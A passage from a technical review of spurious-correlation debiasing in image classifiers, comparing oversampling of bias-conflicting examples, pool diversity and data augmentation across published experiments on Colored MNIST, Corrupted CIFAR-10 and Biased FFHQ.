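| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% (442) | 1% | 0.79 | 23.98 ± 0.00 |

*Mean unbiased accuracy and standard deviation over three runs, from Lee and colleagues. The draws per image follow from the pool sizes.*

Subtracting pairs of results gives the effect of each factor with the other held fixed.

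| Change | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% pool to 5% pool, at the 50% rate | +16.58 | +13.91 |
| 1% pool to 5% pool, at the 1% rate | +28.06 | +12.68 |
| 1% rate to 50% rate, with the 5% pool | +5.80 | +10.33 |
| 1% rate to 50% rate, with the 1% pool | +17.28 | +9.10 |

*Differences in accuracy, in percentage points.*

On both datasets, showing a network many different bias-conflicting images rarely worked better than showing it a few often. On Colored MNIST, the network that saw 2 of these images per batch from the 5% pool scored 77.97%, while the one that saw 128 per batch from the 1% pool scored 67.19%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the scores were 36.66% and 33.08%. In both cases, the better network saw bias-conflicting images 1/64 as often. Lee and colleagues concluded that diversity is "a more crucial factor" than the sampling ratio.

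Oversampling still raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 5.80 and 17.28 points. On Colored MNIST, where the copies were exact, it raised accuracy with the 1% pool from 49.91% to 67.19%. Oversampling alone was not enough, because accuracy with the 1% pool stayed well below accuracy with the 5% pool.

On Colored MNIST, the number of different exceptions and how often they are shown partly substitute for each other. Showing exceptions more often helped much less when the network already had 2,449 different ones. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, showing them more often helped by about the same amount whether the pool of different exceptions was small or large.

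The comparison also has to account for the size of each change, since the pool grew by a factor of 5 and the rate by a factor of 64. If accuracy rose by a fixed amount with each doubling, doubling the pool would add about 9.6 points on Colored MNIST and 5.7 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, while doubling the rate would add about 1.9 and 1.6. These figures are only a rough guide, because pool size and rate were each tested at only two values, too few to show whether gains follow that pattern. Raising the rate takes almost no effort, whereas new exceptions may be expensive or impossible to collect.

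### Noise and the choice of baseline

The 77.97% result has a standard deviation of 6.00 points over only three runs, which weakens two of the comparisons on Colored MNIST. The 5.80-point gain from oversampling the 5% pool has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could be chance. The 10.78-point advantage of showing many images rarely rather than fewer images often is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval, allowing for unequal variances, of about −3 to 24 points.

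The corresponding advantage on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is only 3.58 points, but it is more reliable evidence because the runs varied much less. The same calculation gives an interval of about 2 to 5 points. The standard deviation for the weakest setting on that dataset is 0.00, which may be a mistake, since three independent runs would rarely agree so closely.

The 1% rate is also an unusual baseline for the 5% pool. Under ordinary training on the 5% version of Colored MNIST, a batch of 256 would contain about 11 bias-conflicting images. The low-rate runs included only 2 per batch, less than a fifth of the natural frequency.

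Lee and colleagues report ordinary training on the same datasets elsewhere in the paper, which gives a more practical comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bias-conflicting images at 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.17 | 83.77 | +1.60 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.09 | 67.19 | +15.10 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.42 | 46.99 | +7.57 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 25.82 | 33.08 | +7.26 |

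*Unbiased accuracy (%) under ordinary training and under oversampling, from two experiments by Lee and colleagues.*

With 2,449 exceptions on Colored MNIST, oversampling seems to have added almost nothing to ordinary training. With 491 exceptions it added a good deal, but the result was still 15 points below ordinary training with 2,449. These runs come from separate experiments whose settings may differ slightly.

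### What the experiment leaves open

The 5% pool contained more real images, each with its own digit shape or photographed object, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about altered copies of the same few images. Lee and colleagues attribute the 1% pool's weak results to overfitting, which agrees with the theory of memorisation. But test accuracy alone can't confirm that explanation, and they didn't report how well each network fitted its training exceptions.

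Their explanation of how the additional images help is also untested. They suggest that a small pool may lack certain kinds of digit, such as scribbled or tilted ones, so the network learns the shape incompletely. A test would compare two pools with the same number of images, one with similar shapes and one with varied shapes. In the experiment, the number of images and their variety increased together.

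Two pool sizes are too few to show where adding images would stop helping. Lee and colleagues' ordinary training runs give some indication, since they cover four shares of exceptions. On Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 52.09% at a 1% share to 65.86% at 2% and 82.17% at 5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it rose from 25.82% to 30.06% and 39.42% at the same shares. Neither series levels off, but a larger share also means that exceptions are shown more often, so these runs don't separate the effect of having more different exceptions from the effect of showing them more often.

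Both datasets consist of images 28 or 32 pixels across, with an artificial bias. The fully connected network used for the digits has no built-in way to recognise a stroke that has moved a few pixels, which may make it depend more heavily on seeing many different images. The effect of having more different examples could be much larger or smaller for a pretrained network on photographs.

### From more real images to more augmented copies

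Lee and colleagues took their result as a reason to create new bias-conflicting examples, which they did by swapping features inside the network. They did not propose rotating or recolouring the existing ones, and they criticised earlier methods that restyled or translated whole images, arguing that these could handle only texture biases chosen in advance.

Ahn and colleagues drew a different conclusion in 2022. They cite the 2021 paper for the claim that "just oversampling bias-conflicting samples does not successfully debias", attribute this to a lack of diversity, and say that "data augmentation techniques are required". They apply random rotation and colour jitter to the images they oversample, and Han and colleagues did much the same in 2024.

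The citation goes beyond the experiment in two ways. Oversampling reduced reliance on the shortcut, though not enough, and the experiment never compared exact copies with augmented ones. Extending the result to augmentation requires assuming that an altered copy can partly substitute for a new image.

A simple calculation shows how strong that assumption would have to be. Take a fixed model and $n_c$ bias-conflicting images, and make $m$ augmented versions of each. Suppose that each version is as representative as a new image, and that the model's losses on two versions of the same image have correlation $r$. For estimating the model's average loss, the versions are then worth

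$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n_c\,m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent images. Exact copies have $r=1$, which leaves $n_{\text{eff}}=n_c$. If the versions were unrelated, $r$ would be 0 and every one would count as a new image. For anything in between, the value approaches $n_c/r$ as $m$ grows. The 491 images in the 1% pool could therefore match the 2,449 in the 5% pool only if $r$ were about 0.2 or less.

Slight rotations probably don't bring $r$ that low. A 7 turned by ten degrees keeps its stroke thickness and proportions, so if the original is hard for a model, the rotated one will often be hard too. However, the formula describes a model that isn't being trained on these images. During training, augmentation could also help by making each image harder to memorise, even if it added little information about other exceptions.

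A direct test would train on the 1% pool with exact copies, on the same pool with augmented copies, and on the 5% pool, all at the 50% rate. The result of interest is the share of the gap that augmentation closes:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{A_{\text{augmented}}-A_{\text{copies}}}{A_{\text{more images}}-A_{\text{copies}}}$$

On Colored MNIST, the gap between repeating exact copies and adding more images was 16.58 percentage points. If augmentation raised the 1% pool from 67.19% to 75%, for example, it would close 47% of that gap.

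The Corrupted CIFAR-10 experiment is a partial version of this test. According to the paper's appendix, Lee and colleagues applied random crops and horizontal flips to the dataset's images, presumably including those used here. The 5% pool still had a 13.91-point advantage at the 50% rate. Crops and flips apparently did not make up for the missing images, but we can't tell how much they helped without a run on exact copies.

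### Later experiments on number and frequency

Most later experiments change only one of the two factors or change both together. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) tests how adding training images affects networks trained with methods designed for unbalanced data. Adding only images from the minority class raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6%. Adding only majority images gave little or no gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both kinds in a ratio of 5 to 1 did less than 2% better than adding minority images alone.

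This supports the view that the number of different rare examples limits accuracy even when training compensates for their rarity. However, the rare images belonged to a rare class and were not exceptions to a planted shortcut, and the researchers didn't vary how often the network saw each image.

*Representation Matters* (2021) varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the total size fixed. Under ordinary sampling, this changes both the number of images from a group and how often that group appears in training. It also tested importance weighting and group distributionally robust optimisation, which emphasises the group with the highest loss. Both methods change a group's influence without adding images, so they can help separate the two effects.

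*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) tests sampling strength alone by varying an exponent on the sampling weights from 0.9 to 2.1 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Larger values favour the rare groups more strongly. If a rare image had 100 times the weight of a common one at an exponent of 1, it would have about 16,000 times the weight at 2.1.

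Worst-group accuracy generally improved as the exponent rose from its lowest values, but very large values made training less stable. The researchers suggest that the model may overfit the rare groups when trained on them too often. This roughly fits the idea that copies help up to a point. But the number of different rare images never changed, so the test can't show whether a larger pool would have allowed stronger oversampling.

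*Stable but Wrong* (2026) examines counterexamples given to a network that has already learned a shortcut. The researchers trained the network on CIFAR-10 images so that a small patch influenced its predictions. Adding the patch changed its answer on 33.5% of test images that did not show automobiles, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. They then updated the first network on new data, about half of it patched images of objects other than automobiles, with their true labels, and half clean images of automobiles.

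These updates cut the share of changed answers to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. To separate the effect of breaking the shortcut from that of further training, the researchers used a control group with the same images and labels but no patch. They varied the number of counterexamples but did not compare repeating the same ones with using different ones.

*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports a Colored MNIST experiment that compared training on random, reweighted and balanced subsets of between 100 and 50,000 images. Rebalancing helped more when the bias was stronger. At the strongest setting, with 99% of images in the majority group, a random subset of 100 images would contain one exception on average, and a random subset of 50,000 would contain 500. Larger subsets also contain more ordinary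 images, so comparing subset sizes doesn't isolate the effect of having more exceptions.

The closest later test, in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025), again used Colored MNIST with 249 bias-conflicting images. The method uses a threshold to select the images it treats as exceptions, and a separate setting, $\beta$, to control how strongly it corrects for the bias. At the lowest threshold it selected about 28 images, all true exceptions. Slightly higher thresholds added more exceptions and almost no mistakes, and the best accuracy then came with a lower $\beta$. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of the selected images.

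At an even higher threshold, true exceptions made up less than 40% of the selected images, and the best value of $\beta$ rose again. The first part of this pattern agrees with the 2021 result on Colored MNIST, where a larger pool reduced the benefit of oversampling. But $\beta$ is not a sampling rate, and we cannot tell from its best value how much accuracy each factor contributed.

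## What do colour jitter, rotation and cropping add to a repeated image?

Augmentation is meant to give some of the benefit of more counterexamples without collecting any. It turns 100 draws of a bias-conflicting image into 100 slightly different versions. These changes can hide the details a network would use to memorise the image. Some also alter the cue behind the shortcut.

### The transformations and their settings

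Colour jitter changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of an image by random amounts. In *ColorJitter*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, a brightness setting of $b$ multiplies the brightness by a factor drawn uniformly between $\max(0,1-b)$ and $1+b$. Contrast and saturation work the same way, and a saturation factor of 0 gives a greyscale image. The hue setting $h$, which lies between 0 and 0.5, shifts all colours around the colour wheel by a fraction of a full turn drawn between $-h$ and $h$, so a setting of 0.5 can turn red into cyan.

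PyTorch's colour jitter has settings for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, all 0 by default, which leaves the image unchanged. By default, d3rlpy, a reinforcement-learning library, shifts hue across the whole colour wheel and scales the other three by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. Albumentations' *ColorJitter* scales brightness by only 0.8 to 1.2 by default. Two papers that both mention colour jitter may therefore have changed their images by very different amounts.

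Rotation turns the image by a random angle between $-\varphi$ and $\varphi$, where the user chooses $\varphi$. A fixed-size crop cuts a window at a random position. For example, *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) cuts 28-by-28-pixel windows from 32-by-32 images, which allows 25 positions. A resized crop keeps a random share of the image's area, called the scale, and stretches it back to full size, so objects change in both position and size.

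Let $\mathcal T$ be the distribution of random transformations and $f_\theta(x)$ the network's output for image $x$. With sampling probabilities $r_i$ as before, the augmented loss is

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\;\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Each training step draws an image $i$ and then a transformation $t$, and updates the network on the result, without computing the full expectation. The probability of drawing each image can come from any method, including the disagreement scores of Han and colleagues. If every $t$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to the loss for plain oversampling. Otherwise, the loss is close to zero only if the network correctly classifies almost every altered version of each sampled image.

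### Making an image harder to memorise

A network that has memorised an image by a wobble in one pen stroke must still detect that wobble after the image has been rotated, shifted or dimmed. In the three-example data set from the linear analysis, the model also fitted its single exception through a detail unique to that example, and it misclassified a new exception, with a score of $-0.67$.

Suppose that training now shows $m$ altered versions of the exception. A share $r$ of the private detail's squared length is common to all versions, and the rest falls in a separate coordinate for each. If the other features leave every version short of its margin by $D$, the cheapest memorising weights have a squared length of

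$$D^2\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

This is the same fraction used earlier to convert augmented versions into an effective number of images. Exact copies therefore make memorising no harder, and altered versions can make it harder by a factor of at most $1/r$.

In this data set, the model classifies a new exception correctly once the factor exceeds 6. If half of the detail remains after the transformation ($r=0.5$), even an unlimited number of versions only raises the score from $-0.67$ to $-0.47$. If a tenth remains, the score reaches about $+0.24$. The threshold of 6 is specific to these numbers, but memorisation may remain the easier option after mild alterations in other cases too.

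The core feature in this example is weak but always correct, so using it requires no memorising. If the core feature is noisy, the core solution in the simplified version of the model by Sagawa and colleagues has to memorise many common images, and augmentation increases the penalty for memorising those too. With 60,000 images, 300 exceptions and $r=0.1$, the views from 100 epochs raise the shortcut solution's penalty from 1,201 to about 12,000 and the core solution's from about 27,700 to 234,000, so the shortcut's is still far lower. Augmentation should therefore help most where the core feature is reliable but slow to learn, as digit shape seems to be.

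### Changing the cue itself

Colour jitter can also weaken the shortcut directly when the cue is colour. Suppose each of ten digits has its own fully saturated colour, evenly spaced around the colour wheel. If a jittered digit could have started as any of $k$ colours, a model that uses hue alone can do no better than guess among the $k$ matching digits. With a hue setting of 0.2, $k$ is about 4, so the shortcut's accuracy on bias-aligned images falls from 100% to about 25%. With a setting of 0.5, it falls to 10%, which is chance.

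Colour jitter weakens the bias feature in every image in the batch, whereas making an image harder to memorise matters mainly for the exceptions. In the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived for early training, $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$, oversampling lowers the effective share $\alpha$ of bias-aligned examples, and colour jitter lowers the strength $\beta_s$ of the bias feature. Rotating a red digit leaves it red, so on coloured digits rotation can only help by making the images harder to memorise.

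Which transformations affect the cue depends on the dataset.

| Dataset | Bias attribute | Colour jitter | Rotation | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour | changes it | no effect | no effect |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of corruption | changes it for some classes | little effect | little effect |
| Biased FFHQ | gender | no effect | no effect | little effect |
| Waterbirds | background | may blur the difference | little effect | can remove part of it |

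*Likely effect of each transformation on the bias attribute, judged from how each dataset was built.*

Three of the ten corruptions in Corrupted CIFAR-10 change brightness, contrast and saturation, the same properties that colour jitter varies. A gain from colour jitter on that dataset, or on coloured digits, is therefore weak evidence about memorisation.

Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixel values to some of the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10, placing this cue in the upper half of cat images and the lower half of dog images. In one version of the training set, the row moved up or down by up to 2 pixels in each epoch while every other pixel stayed the same. The test images had no such row.

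Moving the row improved test accuracy even when its positions in the two classes never overlapped. A network could still have told the classes apart by the row, but this was apparently harder to learn. The gain can't have come from making the animals' own details harder to memorise, because moving only the row left them unchanged. Random cropping, which also moves the animal, sometimes improved accuracy more. But the photographs without a row lacked the cue rather than contradicting it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to bias-conflicting images.

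On Colored MNIST, Ahn and colleagues combined colour jitter, rotation and resized crops but did not list their ranges. Two results suggest that the jitter left much of the colour cue intact. Their biased model, trained with the same augmentation, scored only 18.12% on the unbiased test set when 0.5% of training images were bias-conflicting, so it still relied heavily on colour. They also reversed the task, making colour the class and digit shape the bias attribute. Their method then reached 98.92% at the same 0.5% share, which would be impossible if the jitter had erased the differences between colours.

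### Thirty thousand views of 300 images

In the running example, training draws each of the 300 bias-conflicting images about 100 times per epoch and each bias-aligned image about once every two epochs. A training program can therefore use the same random transformation settings for every image in a batch, without identifying the exceptions, and still produce about 200 times as many views of each rare image as of each common one.

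Some transformations can produce only a few distinct versions of an image. With 25 crop positions, an image drawn 100 times in the first epoch will appear in nearly all of them, and after that the network sees exact repeats. Rotation angles and jitter factors vary continuously, so they rarely produce the same image twice, though many of the results are nearly identical.

None of these forms contains another person's handwriting, and a cropped photograph of an older woman still shows the same face in the same pose. If two versions of an image have correlation $r=0.3$, the second counts as about 0.54 of a new image by the earlier formula. But at the same correlation, 100 versions together count as only 3.3 images, so the 30,000 views in an epoch are equivalent to about 980 independent images.

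Shen and colleagues compared altered images with new ones and got a result more favourable to augmentation. They built CIFAR-10 training sets of 50,000 images, varying the share that were different photographs and filling the rest with altered versions of those photographs, which stayed fixed throughout training. When at least half of the images were different photographs, an altered image improved test accuracy nearly as much as a new one.

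At $p=0.5$ the set had 25,000 different photographs, about 2,500 per class, and only one altered version of each. The formula predicts the largest gain per added image from a second version. Accuracy may also have been levelling off by then, which would make any two kinds of added image appear similarly useful. The result shows that a small shift can be surprisingly useful in a large, balanced dataset, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a hundred versions of each of 300 exceptions.

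### Which features a network learns first

Shen and colleagues also analysed mathematically how augmentation changes the order in which a network learns features. In their model, an input consists of patches, each a vector with $d$ entries, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One patch contains one of $K$ possible core features, $y\,v_k$, such as a cow facing left or a cow facing right. Feature $k$ appears in a share $\rho_k$ of the examples. Another patch contains noise specific to the example, with a length of about $\sigma_\xi$. The other patches contain at most a weak trace of some core feature, pointing to the wrong class.

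The network has two layers. It multiplies each patch by each of a few weight vectors $w$ and passes each result $z$ through a function close to $z^q/q$ for small positive $z$, where $q\ge3$. This function is nearly flat around zero, so the responses that are already strongest grow fastest during training.

The network can fit example $j$ by responding to its core feature or to its noise vector $\xi_j$. Let $g=w\cdot v_k$ and $h=y_j\,w\cdot\xi_j$ measure the two responses. Early in training, leaving out constant factors,

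$$\frac{dg}{dt}\approx\rho_k\,g^{\,q-1},\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}\approx\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{n}\,h^{\,q-1}$$

Every example with feature $k$ contributes to the growth of $g$, but only example $j$ contributes much to the growth of $h$. If the initial weights have size $\sigma_0$, then $g$ starts near $\sigma_0$ and $h$ near $\sigma_0\sigma_\xi$. Solving the equations gives the time each response needs to become large:

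$$T_{\text{learn}}\approx\frac{1}{\rho_k\,\sigma_0^{\,q-2}},\qquad T_{\text{memorise}}\approx\frac{n}{\sigma_\xi^{\,q}\,\sigma_0^{\,q-2}}$$

The network memorises the training examples that have a feature before it learns the feature itself when the number of those examples, $n\rho_k$, is much smaller than $\sigma_\xi^{\,q}$. After the network has memorised them, the loss on those examples is small, so further training does little to teach it the feature.

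Shen and colleagues do not discuss oversampling, but their calculation extends to it. Suppose that $n_k$ different examples have the rare feature and that training draws each with probability $r_i$. Then $\rho_k$ becomes $n_k r_i$ and $1/n$ becomes $r_i$. When the two are compared, $r_i$ cancels, so memorising comes first when $n_k$ is much smaller than $\sigma_\xi^{\,q}$. Drawing an example 100 times as often therefore speeds up learning the feature and memorising the example equally. Augmentation that changes the noise in each draw but keeps the core feature slows only memorising.

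Their theorem uses a more powerful augmentation, made up of $K-1$ transformations that turn each core feature into another, as a mirror image turns a cow facing right into one facing left. The training set grows from $n$ to $nK$ examples, and every feature appears in $n$ of them. The transformed noise also has about as little in common with the original noise as an unrelated example's noise would.

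The formal result requires one common feature and several rare ones, with $n\rho_k \ll \sigma_\xi^{\,q} \ll n$ for each rare feature. It also requires small initial weights and a dimension $d$ much larger than $n^2$. The result describes each network at the moment it first classifies its whole training set with a clear margin. Without augmentation, the network has learned none of the rare features and gets nearly half of the test examples that depend on them wrong, which is close to guessing. With augmentation, it learns all $K$ features, and its test error tends to zero as $d$ grows.

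One of the paper's parameter choices is $q=3$, $\sigma_\xi=d^{0.1}$, $n=d^{0.33}$ and $K=d^{0.06}$. If $d=10^{10}$ and half of the examples have the common feature, there are about 2,000 examples and four features. Each rare feature has about 330 examples, which is below the threshold $\sigma_\xi^{\,q}$ of 1,000, and augmentation raises the count to 2,000. Without augmentation, the test error would be about 25%. These figures are only illustrative because the theorem describes a limit and ignores constants, and such a large $d$ is far from the conditions of ordinary images. The theorem also doesn't rule out the network learning the rare features with longer training.

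The theorem does not cover shortcuts. Shen and colleagues only sketch that case, arguing that a bias feature grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. The theorem's transformations make new examples of rare features out of common ones, as flipping a photograph can produce the rarer orientation from the more common one. But no rotation or crop turns a camel in a desert into a camel in a pasture, so ordinary augmentation of bias-conflicting images only gives the network more views of the same few exceptions.

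### Choosing a transformation that keeps the label

A useful transformation changes something irrelevant to the label and leaves the correct label unchanged. Rotating a handwritten 6 by ten degrees does both, but rotating it by 180 degrees produces a 9 that is still labelled 6. If the image is an oversampled exception, training repeats this mistake many times per epoch.

This error can strengthen the shortcut. If rotation angles cover the full circle, handwritten 6s and 9s look almost alike, and a network that uses only shape can do little better than give each label a probability of one half, so its loss on those digits stays near $\log 2\approx0.69$. Rotation has therefore removed the useful feature, shape, while the misleading one, colour, still separates nearly all the 6s from the 9s in the training set.

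Cropping can fail in the same way. A crop covering 10% of the area of a 28×28-pixel digit image is about 9 pixels across and may contain only part of a stroke in the digit's usual colour. On Waterbirds, a crop that misses the bird leaves a picture of water labelled "waterbird", which teaches the network only the shortcut.

Colour jitter can make the label wrong when colour defines the class, as in sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. The hair-colour task on CelebA is a borderline case, because strong changes in brightness or hue could make blond hair look brown. Ahn and colleagues augmented their other image datasets but not CelebA. They give no reason, but leaving CelebA unaugmented avoids this problem.

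Someone who doesn't know the bias attribute can still check whether a transformation keeps the label, because that depends only on the class. But to choose one that also disturbs the shortcut cue, they have to guess what the cue is. Shen and colleagues give the example of cows on grass, where blurring removes the fine texture of the grass but leaves the outline of the cow. The same blur would do little against a shortcut based on large patches of sand or water.

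### Where training pipelines apply augmentation

Ahn and colleagues' method, per-sample gradient-based debiasing (PGD), transforms every image in both training stages. The first stage trains a biased model on uniformly drawn images, and the second trains the final model on oversampled ones. Between the stages, PGD computes each image's gradient norm on the unaltered image, so the sampling probabilities don't depend on a random crop or rotation.

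Augmentation in the first stage makes the exceptions harder to memorise, so they are more likely to remain errors that the method can detect. Less memorisation also helps the final model, which starts from the biased model's parameters and would inherit anything already memorised. But strong colour jitter would stop the biased model from learning a colour shortcut, and its errors would then no longer identify the exceptions.

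Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, add augmented copies of the exceptions instead. Their method, MoDAD, labels an image bias-conflicting if a biased model represents it very differently from other images of its class. It then takes a network trained in the ordinary way and trains it further on batches drawn about equally from the images labelled bias-conflicting and those labelled bias-aligned. It adds three augmented versions of each bias-conflicting image to the batch, so the bias-conflicting group outnumbers the bias-aligned group by about four to one.

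If MoDAD identified the 300 exceptions in the running example perfectly, each would appear about 400 times per epoch, 300 of them as added versions. Exceptions would then account for 80% of the average loss instead of 50%. MoDAD therefore changes both how often the network sees the exceptions and how varied they look, and comparing it with an evenly mixed batch can't separate the two effects. A fair control would add three exact copies wherever MoDAD adds three altered versions.

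Pastore and colleagues do not specify which transformations produce the three versions. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, the operations they list for training images include random crops and flips. For Biased FFHQ they list resizing, padding and rescaling of pixel values, and for Waterbirds only resizing and rescaling. None of the operations listed for Biased FFHQ or Waterbirds is random, so if the added versions used only these, they would be exact copies.

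The benefit of MoDAD's extra copies also depends on finding the right images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, its detector had an average F1 score of 0.68. F1 combines the share of selected images that are true exceptions with the share of exceptions that the detector finds. If both shares were 0.68, about a third of the copied images would be bias-aligned, and copying those reinforces the shortcut. PGD avoids a hard division into groups, but it also draws bias-aligned images with large gradient norms more often, which gives them more augmented views.

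## How much does augmentation add to resampling, and where does it fail?

Three papers each report the accuracy of a resampling method trained with and without augmentation. Augmentation raised accuracy in every case, by between 1 and 16 percentage points. None of the papers reports this comparison for ordinary training, so some of the gain may be what augmentation would add to any image classifier.

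### Crops and flips on partly grey photographs

Wang, Qinami and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019). They turned half of the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set grey: 5% of the images in five of the ten classes, and 95% in the other five. Whether a photograph has colour therefore only narrows it down to five likely classes, so the shortcut is weaker than colour in Colored MNIST. The test set contains each image twice, once in colour and once in grey.

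The 5% of each class that break the pattern total 2,500 images. Wang and colleagues sampled these more often, so that colour and grey images were equally common in every class. They trained an 18-layer residual network from scratch for 200 epochs. To augment an image, they added a 4-pixel border, took a random crop of the original size and sometimes flipped it left to right.

With this augmentation, ordinary training scored 88.5% and oversampling 89.1%. Oversampling without it scored only 79.2%, which they put down to overfitting.

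Crops and flips leave a colour photograph in colour, so the 9.9-point difference can't come from disturbing the cue. It also came from only 162 versions of each image, since the crop window has 81 possible positions and the image has two orientations. If an epoch is 50,000 draws, each rare image is drawn about 2,000 times during training, or about 12 times per version. The augmented network's training loss still fell to zero, but what it learned evidently carried over better to new images.

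Augmentation made oversampling usable here, but the combination did little about the shortcut. It beat ordinary training by only 0.6 points. On colour test images it reached 89.2% accuracy, whereas a network trained entirely on grey photographs, with no cue to learn, reached 93.0%. Another method from the same paper came closer, averaging 92.0% over the whole test set. It uses a shared network with separate output layers for colour and grey images, and adds their scores.

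### Coloured digits and the biased model

Ahn and colleagues ran a more informative test on digits. Their method, PGD, trains a biased model and then oversamples the images with large gradients. They removed augmentation, the GCE loss for the biased model, or both, but always kept the resampling. They used Colored MNIST, where 0.5% of the images were bias-conflicting, and Multi-bias MNIST, where each bias attribute conflicted with the digit 10% of the time.

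| Dataset | Loss for the biased model | No augmentation | Augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | cross-entropy | 84.93 ± 0.79 | 91.19 ± 0.97 | +6.26 |
| Colored MNIST | GCE | 93.18 ± 1.07 | 96.88 ± 0.28 | +3.70 |
| Multi-bias MNIST | cross-entropy | 40.58 ± 3.39 | 46.70 ± 1.10 | +6.12 |
| Multi-bias MNIST | GCE | 45.70 ± 2.91 | 61.38 ± 4.41 | +15.68 |

*Unbiased accuracy (%) of PGD, from Ahn and colleagues, with the gain from augmentation in percentage points.*

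Resampling with exact copies did surprisingly well. Without augmentation or GCE, PGD scored 84.93% on Colored MNIST, while ordinary training with augmentation scored 60.94%. On Multi-bias MNIST, the scores were 40.58% and 25.23%. On Colored MNIST, the simpler dataset, resampling without either component accounted for 24 of the 36 points by which the full method beat ordinary training. Some of that gain may come from longer training, because PGD's final model continues from the biased one.

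These numbers are hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' claim, repeated by Ahn and colleagues, that oversampling alone does not debias a model. The network's small size and regularisation may partly explain the discrepancy. Judging by its layer sizes, it has only about 38,000 parameters, and it uses dropout, batch normalisation and an L2 penalty. It probably had less capacity to memorise than the large networks in which Sagawa and colleagues found that upweighting failed.

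How much GCE and augmentation add to each other depends on the dataset. On Multi-bias MNIST, augmentation added far more when the biased model used GCE. On Colored MNIST, it added fewer points with GCE, but there were also fewer errors left to remove, and it removed 54% of them, compared with 42% without GCE. If each score averages three runs, as in the paper's main results, the gains with and without GCE differ by about 2.6 standard errors on each dataset, so both differences are likely but not certain to be real.

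Ahn and colleagues conclude that GCE matters more on Colored MNIST and augmentation matters more on Multi-bias MNIST. The second conclusion is based on the difference between 46.70% and 45.70%, which is well within the noise.

Another test kept the augmentation but changed how PGD chooses images. Sampling in proportion to each image's final loss under the biased model, instead of its gradient norm, reduced accuracy on Colored MNIST from 96.88% to 30.63%, half the score of ordinary training. Augmentation evidently can't make up for badly chosen sampling probabilities.

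### How many altered views are enough?

Ahn and colleagues and Han and colleagues also compared resampling with reweighting, and augmented the images under both methods. Reweighting uses each exception once per epoch, so 100 epochs produce 100 altered views of it. Resampling produces about 10,000 if the exceptions fill half of every batch, as in the running example.

On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, resampling provided more views than reweighting but did only slightly better. It scored 96.88% against 94.70% in PGD, and 97.52% against 95.04% in the method of Han and colleagues. Both groups cite earlier theoretical work and attribute the difference to steadier training. Unless the steadier training did harm, the additional views added at most about 2.5 points. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which further versions of one image soon add little.

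### Faces and the starting point

Han and colleagues tested augmentation on photographs as well as digits. Their ablation also tests starting the final model from the biased one. All five rows below use resampling.

| Starts from biased model | GCE | Augmentation | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 5% | Biased FFHQ, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 66.13 | 95.32 | 54.60 |
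| no | yes | yes | 66.47 | 95.21 | 55.60 |
| yes | no | no | 89.06 | 97.36 | 57.47 |
| yes | yes | no | 95.94 | 97.66 | 63.40 |
| yes | yes | yes | 97.52 | 98.62 | 76.80 |

*Accuracy (%) in the ablation by Han and colleagues. The first two columns of scores are unbiased accuracy.*

The last two rows differ only in augmentation, which added 1.58 and 0.96 points on the two versions of Colored MNIST and 13.40 points on the bias-conflicting faces. It removed a similar share of the remaining errors in each case (39%, 41% and 37%).

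The result on faces is more informative because neither colour jitter nor rotation hides whether a face is a man's or a woman's, so the gain is unlikely to come from weakening the cue. Accuracy also improved only on the bias-conflicting faces. Half of the unbiased test set is bias-aligned, so accuracy on that half can be calculated from the two published accuracies, and it barely changed, from 98.5% to 98.3%. The training set has only 96 bias-conflicting faces, and memorisation should be easiest when there are so few.

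When the final model did not start from the biased one, adding GCE and augmentation together raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces only from 54.60% to 55.60%, while ordinary training with augmentation scored 55.93%. On faces, resampling with augmentation beat ordinary training only when Han and colleagues started the final model from the biased one. They did not add GCE and augmentation separately without that starting point, so one could have helped while the other did harm.

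Han and colleagues expected the starting point to matter because their sampling weights assume a larger loss on the bias-conflicting group. They measured this gap in the biased model on both digits and faces, but not in a randomly initialised network (on digits) or a pretrained one (on faces). However, a model that continues from an earlier one has also had more training in total, and the ablation doesn't include a fresh model trained for equally long.

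Pastore and colleagues found nearly the opposite with MoDAD, their method that detects exceptions as anomalies. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions, it scored 50.48% when the final stage started from an ordinarily trained model and 38.35% when it started from the GCE-trained one. They argue that a deliberately biased model is harder to correct. Their final stage also uses a very small learning rate, 0.00001, which may not be enough to undo a strong shortcut. Together, the two results suggest that the best starting point depends on the rest of the training procedure.

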